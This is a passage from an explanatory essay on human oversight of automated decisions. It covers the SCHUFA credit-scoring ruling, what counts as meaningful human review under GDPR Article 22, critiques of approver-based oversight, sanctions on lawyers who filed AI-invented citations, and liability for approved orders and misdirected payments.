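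The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to make in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. A woman who was refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people could be left without an explanation, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to.

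The deciding factor in the judgment is how much the outcome depends on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost all consumer loan applications with a low score. Like a high approval rate, this finding doesn't show whether loan officers were careless. But if an officer has only the score to go on, the applicant is in much the same position whether or not the officer is careful.

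#### What makes involvement meaningful

In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned organisations against "fabricating human involvement" to avoid Article 22. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office similarly expects reviewers to weigh the software's recommendation against other factors and not apply it routinely. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", but it also permits such decisions in more situations than before.

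A Dutch appeal court used a similar test in 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' role in the decision was much more than symbolic.

An official in a benefits office might get 200 cases a day, each with a prefilled decision and a letter ready to send. In a seven-hour day, she has about two minutes per case. She knows the rules and is allowed to reject any decision, so she appears to have competence and authority. But if a file takes ten minutes to read, she can't consider all the relevant data. And if every rejection means writing a new decision and missing her daily target, she can't use her authority often.

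Most of her approvals probably don't count as meaningful involvement under the regulators' standard, though the few cases she reads in full may. An applicant would struggle to prove that she wasn't meaningfully involved, because the best evidence would be her review times, like those from the Utah judges, and the office holds that data. The office could meet the standard more easily if it gave her 30 cases a day that needed her judgement and openly treated the rest as automated decisions, with the legal safeguards that apply to them.

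The EU may change the rule. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a wider package on data and privacy. That package was still going through the legislative process in mid-2026, according to DLA Piper, an international law firm.

### Two objections to relying on the approver

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks such rules can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 of these policies. He argues that people can't provide the oversight the policies require, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who approves its decisions.

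In the experiments on AI-prepared work, people missed between about 40% and 86% of the errors, which supports much of Green's first claim. His second claim is harder to establish because it assumes that at least some agencies would have rejected or improved the system without the promise of human oversight, and nobody can observe what they would have done. Green's remedy doesn't depend on the second claim. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they start using the algorithm. The benefits office would have to test whether its official catches wrong decisions at 200 cases a day.

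In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system, here the approver, can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

An Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver was at fault, but the company had given her a monitoring job that people are known to do badly.

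The benefits official could end up in the same position. Her managers chose the software and the daily target, but her name is on the letters. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the maker's instructions. Instructions to review every case carefully would protect the maker even if nobody could follow them and still meet the daily target.

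#### The reply

People who favor having a named approver can accept that people miss many errors. They argue that someone who must answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it, and that anyone harmed by the mistake has someone to hold to account.

The first point fits the earlier cost example. A check that costs $0.50 and saves the firm $1.40 on average is worth only $0.14 to a manager who expects to bear a tenth of the loss. If she had to bear all of it, the check would be worth more to her than it costs. But liability helps only if she can find the error by checking, and otherwise just moves the loss onto her.

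The second point is weaker, at least against an organisation. Employers are generally liable for the negligence of their employees, and they have more money. A victim therefore rarely needs to identify who clicked, and may do better if the case is about the firm's choice of software and workload.

### Lawyers who didn't check

Lawyers who file documents written with AI are a good test of whether liability makes people check, because their conditions strongly favour checking. Kaste (2026) explains in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that a lawyer is responsible for the accuracy of a filing however it was produced. Lawyers have the training and authority to correct a draft, and they can find out in a minute or two whether a cited case exists. Those who don't check may have to pay the penalty themselves.

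Many still didn't check. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 cases as of November 23, 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most involve people representing themselves, but hundreds involve lawyers.

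#### What the penalties are

Vaquill, a legal data company, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers when it analysed the database on October 12. Only 158 of them listed a sum of money. The median was $3,000, and some of the sums include the other side's legal fees. Professional sanctions appeared in 116 entries, while some entries record no more than a warning.

The largest sum was about $110,000, in an Oregon case. After the fake citations came to light, the lawyers' side deleted them but kept the statements of law the citations were meant to support, which the court called a coverup. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have punished them less severely if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing. The European Court of Human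 Rights went further and banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

Judges don't always punish everyone who was formally responsible. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers had broken conduct rules but only two received $3,000 sanctions. The third said he had been given the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. If the judge spared him because of his late involvement, the case shows how a court can avoid creating a moral crumple zone, where someone is blamed for errors they had little control over.

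A typical fine may be too small, by itself, to justify the cost of checking. Suppose checking the citations in a brief takes two hours at $300 an hour, or $600. If a $3,000 fine were the only risk, checking would be worth the cost only if an unchecked brief had more than a one in five chance of leading to a fine. The damage to a lawyer's reputation and the harm to the client can be far worse, so most lawyers have a stronger reason to check than the fine alone.

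#### Have penalties reduced the problem?

Sanctions clearly didn't reduce the number of cases over fake citations in the first few years. By Vaquill's count, American cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and there were already 361 by mid-October 2026. Courts imposed harsher sanctions because they found that lighter ones hadn't worked, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026). Even a personal warning sometimes failed. An Alabama lawyer promised not to repeat the mistake, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, according to a judge quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

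The number of cases worldwide now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November.

Some of this decline may disappear as more decisions reach the database. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026, it listed 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, according to Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The other 939 were from earlier years, so about a quarter of those were added after 2025 ended. If the third quarter of 2026 is missing a similar share, its true total is close to 500, and the number did not fall between the first and third quarters.

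But lawyers are using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of cases stays level while use grows, a smaller share of AI-assisted filings is going wrong.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. Demir doubts that newer models have solved the problem and cites a study in which invented citations didn't consistently decline over eight generations of ChatGPT models. The latest model Demir names from that study, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, so later models may have improved. Tools that look up real cases could also reduce invented citations even if the models themselves haven't improved.

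The errors may also be getting harder to find. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support. A federal appeals court remarked in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by typing its name into a database, but she has to read it to know whether it supports her argument. Some lawyers may have learned from sanctions to do only the first check.

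Nobody can yet separate the effect of penalties from that of better software. American courts have no central system for reporting these sanctions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, so it is unknown whether larger ones deter more. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help, because only lawyers can lose a licence. If cases involving lawyers fell much faster, penalties would be a more likely cause.

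The lawyers' example therefore gives only limited support to the reply to Green and Elish. Hundreds of lawyers skipped an easy check even though they were personally liable. Liability would probably do less to make the benefits official check, because that check is hard and the official doesn't have time for it.

### Who pays for an approved mistake?

Suppose the office manager approves the order for 4,000 hinges and the supplier ships them. Buying supplies is part of her job, so her order normally binds the firm.

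In the United States, a firm could be bound by a contract its software made even if no employee had seen it. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows electronic agents to form a contract without a person reviewing what they did. The law treats such software as a tool of whoever uses it. An employee's final click therefore does little to create the firm's obligation, though it makes it harder for the firm to escape.

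The same act lets someone undo a transaction if she made a mistake while dealing with the other side's automated system and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return the goods or follow the seller's instructions, and not have benefited from the goods. This rule won't help her if the supplier's website showed an order summary before the final click. It is also unclear whether an error by her own AI agent counts as her mistake.

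If the manager emailed the order to a salesperson, the ordinary law of mistake applies. An American court may release a buyer from a seriously mistaken order if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. A supplier that had always sold the workshop 400 hinges at a time arguably had reason to question an order for 4,000. But a court could decide that the manager took the risk when she approved the order without checking it.

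Consumers in the EU can often undo a purchase more easily, because they can return most online orders within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover business purchases, goods made to order or hotel bookings for particular dates.

#### A payment to the wrong account

Bank transfers are harder to reverse. Suppose the manager approves a payment with the supplier's name but a thief's account number. For business transfers in the United States, section 4A-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the receiving bank rely on the number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The furniture maker bears the loss if its own bank had notified it that payments might be made by number alone, as banks commonly do in their account agreements. The firm can try to recover the money from the thief.

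This leaves the customer with the loss from a kind of error that people are bad at noticing and software can easily detect. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer approves a euro transfer, and warn her if it doesn't. If the bank fails to do this and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it has to refund her. A customer who sees the warning and pays anyway will usually bear the loss.
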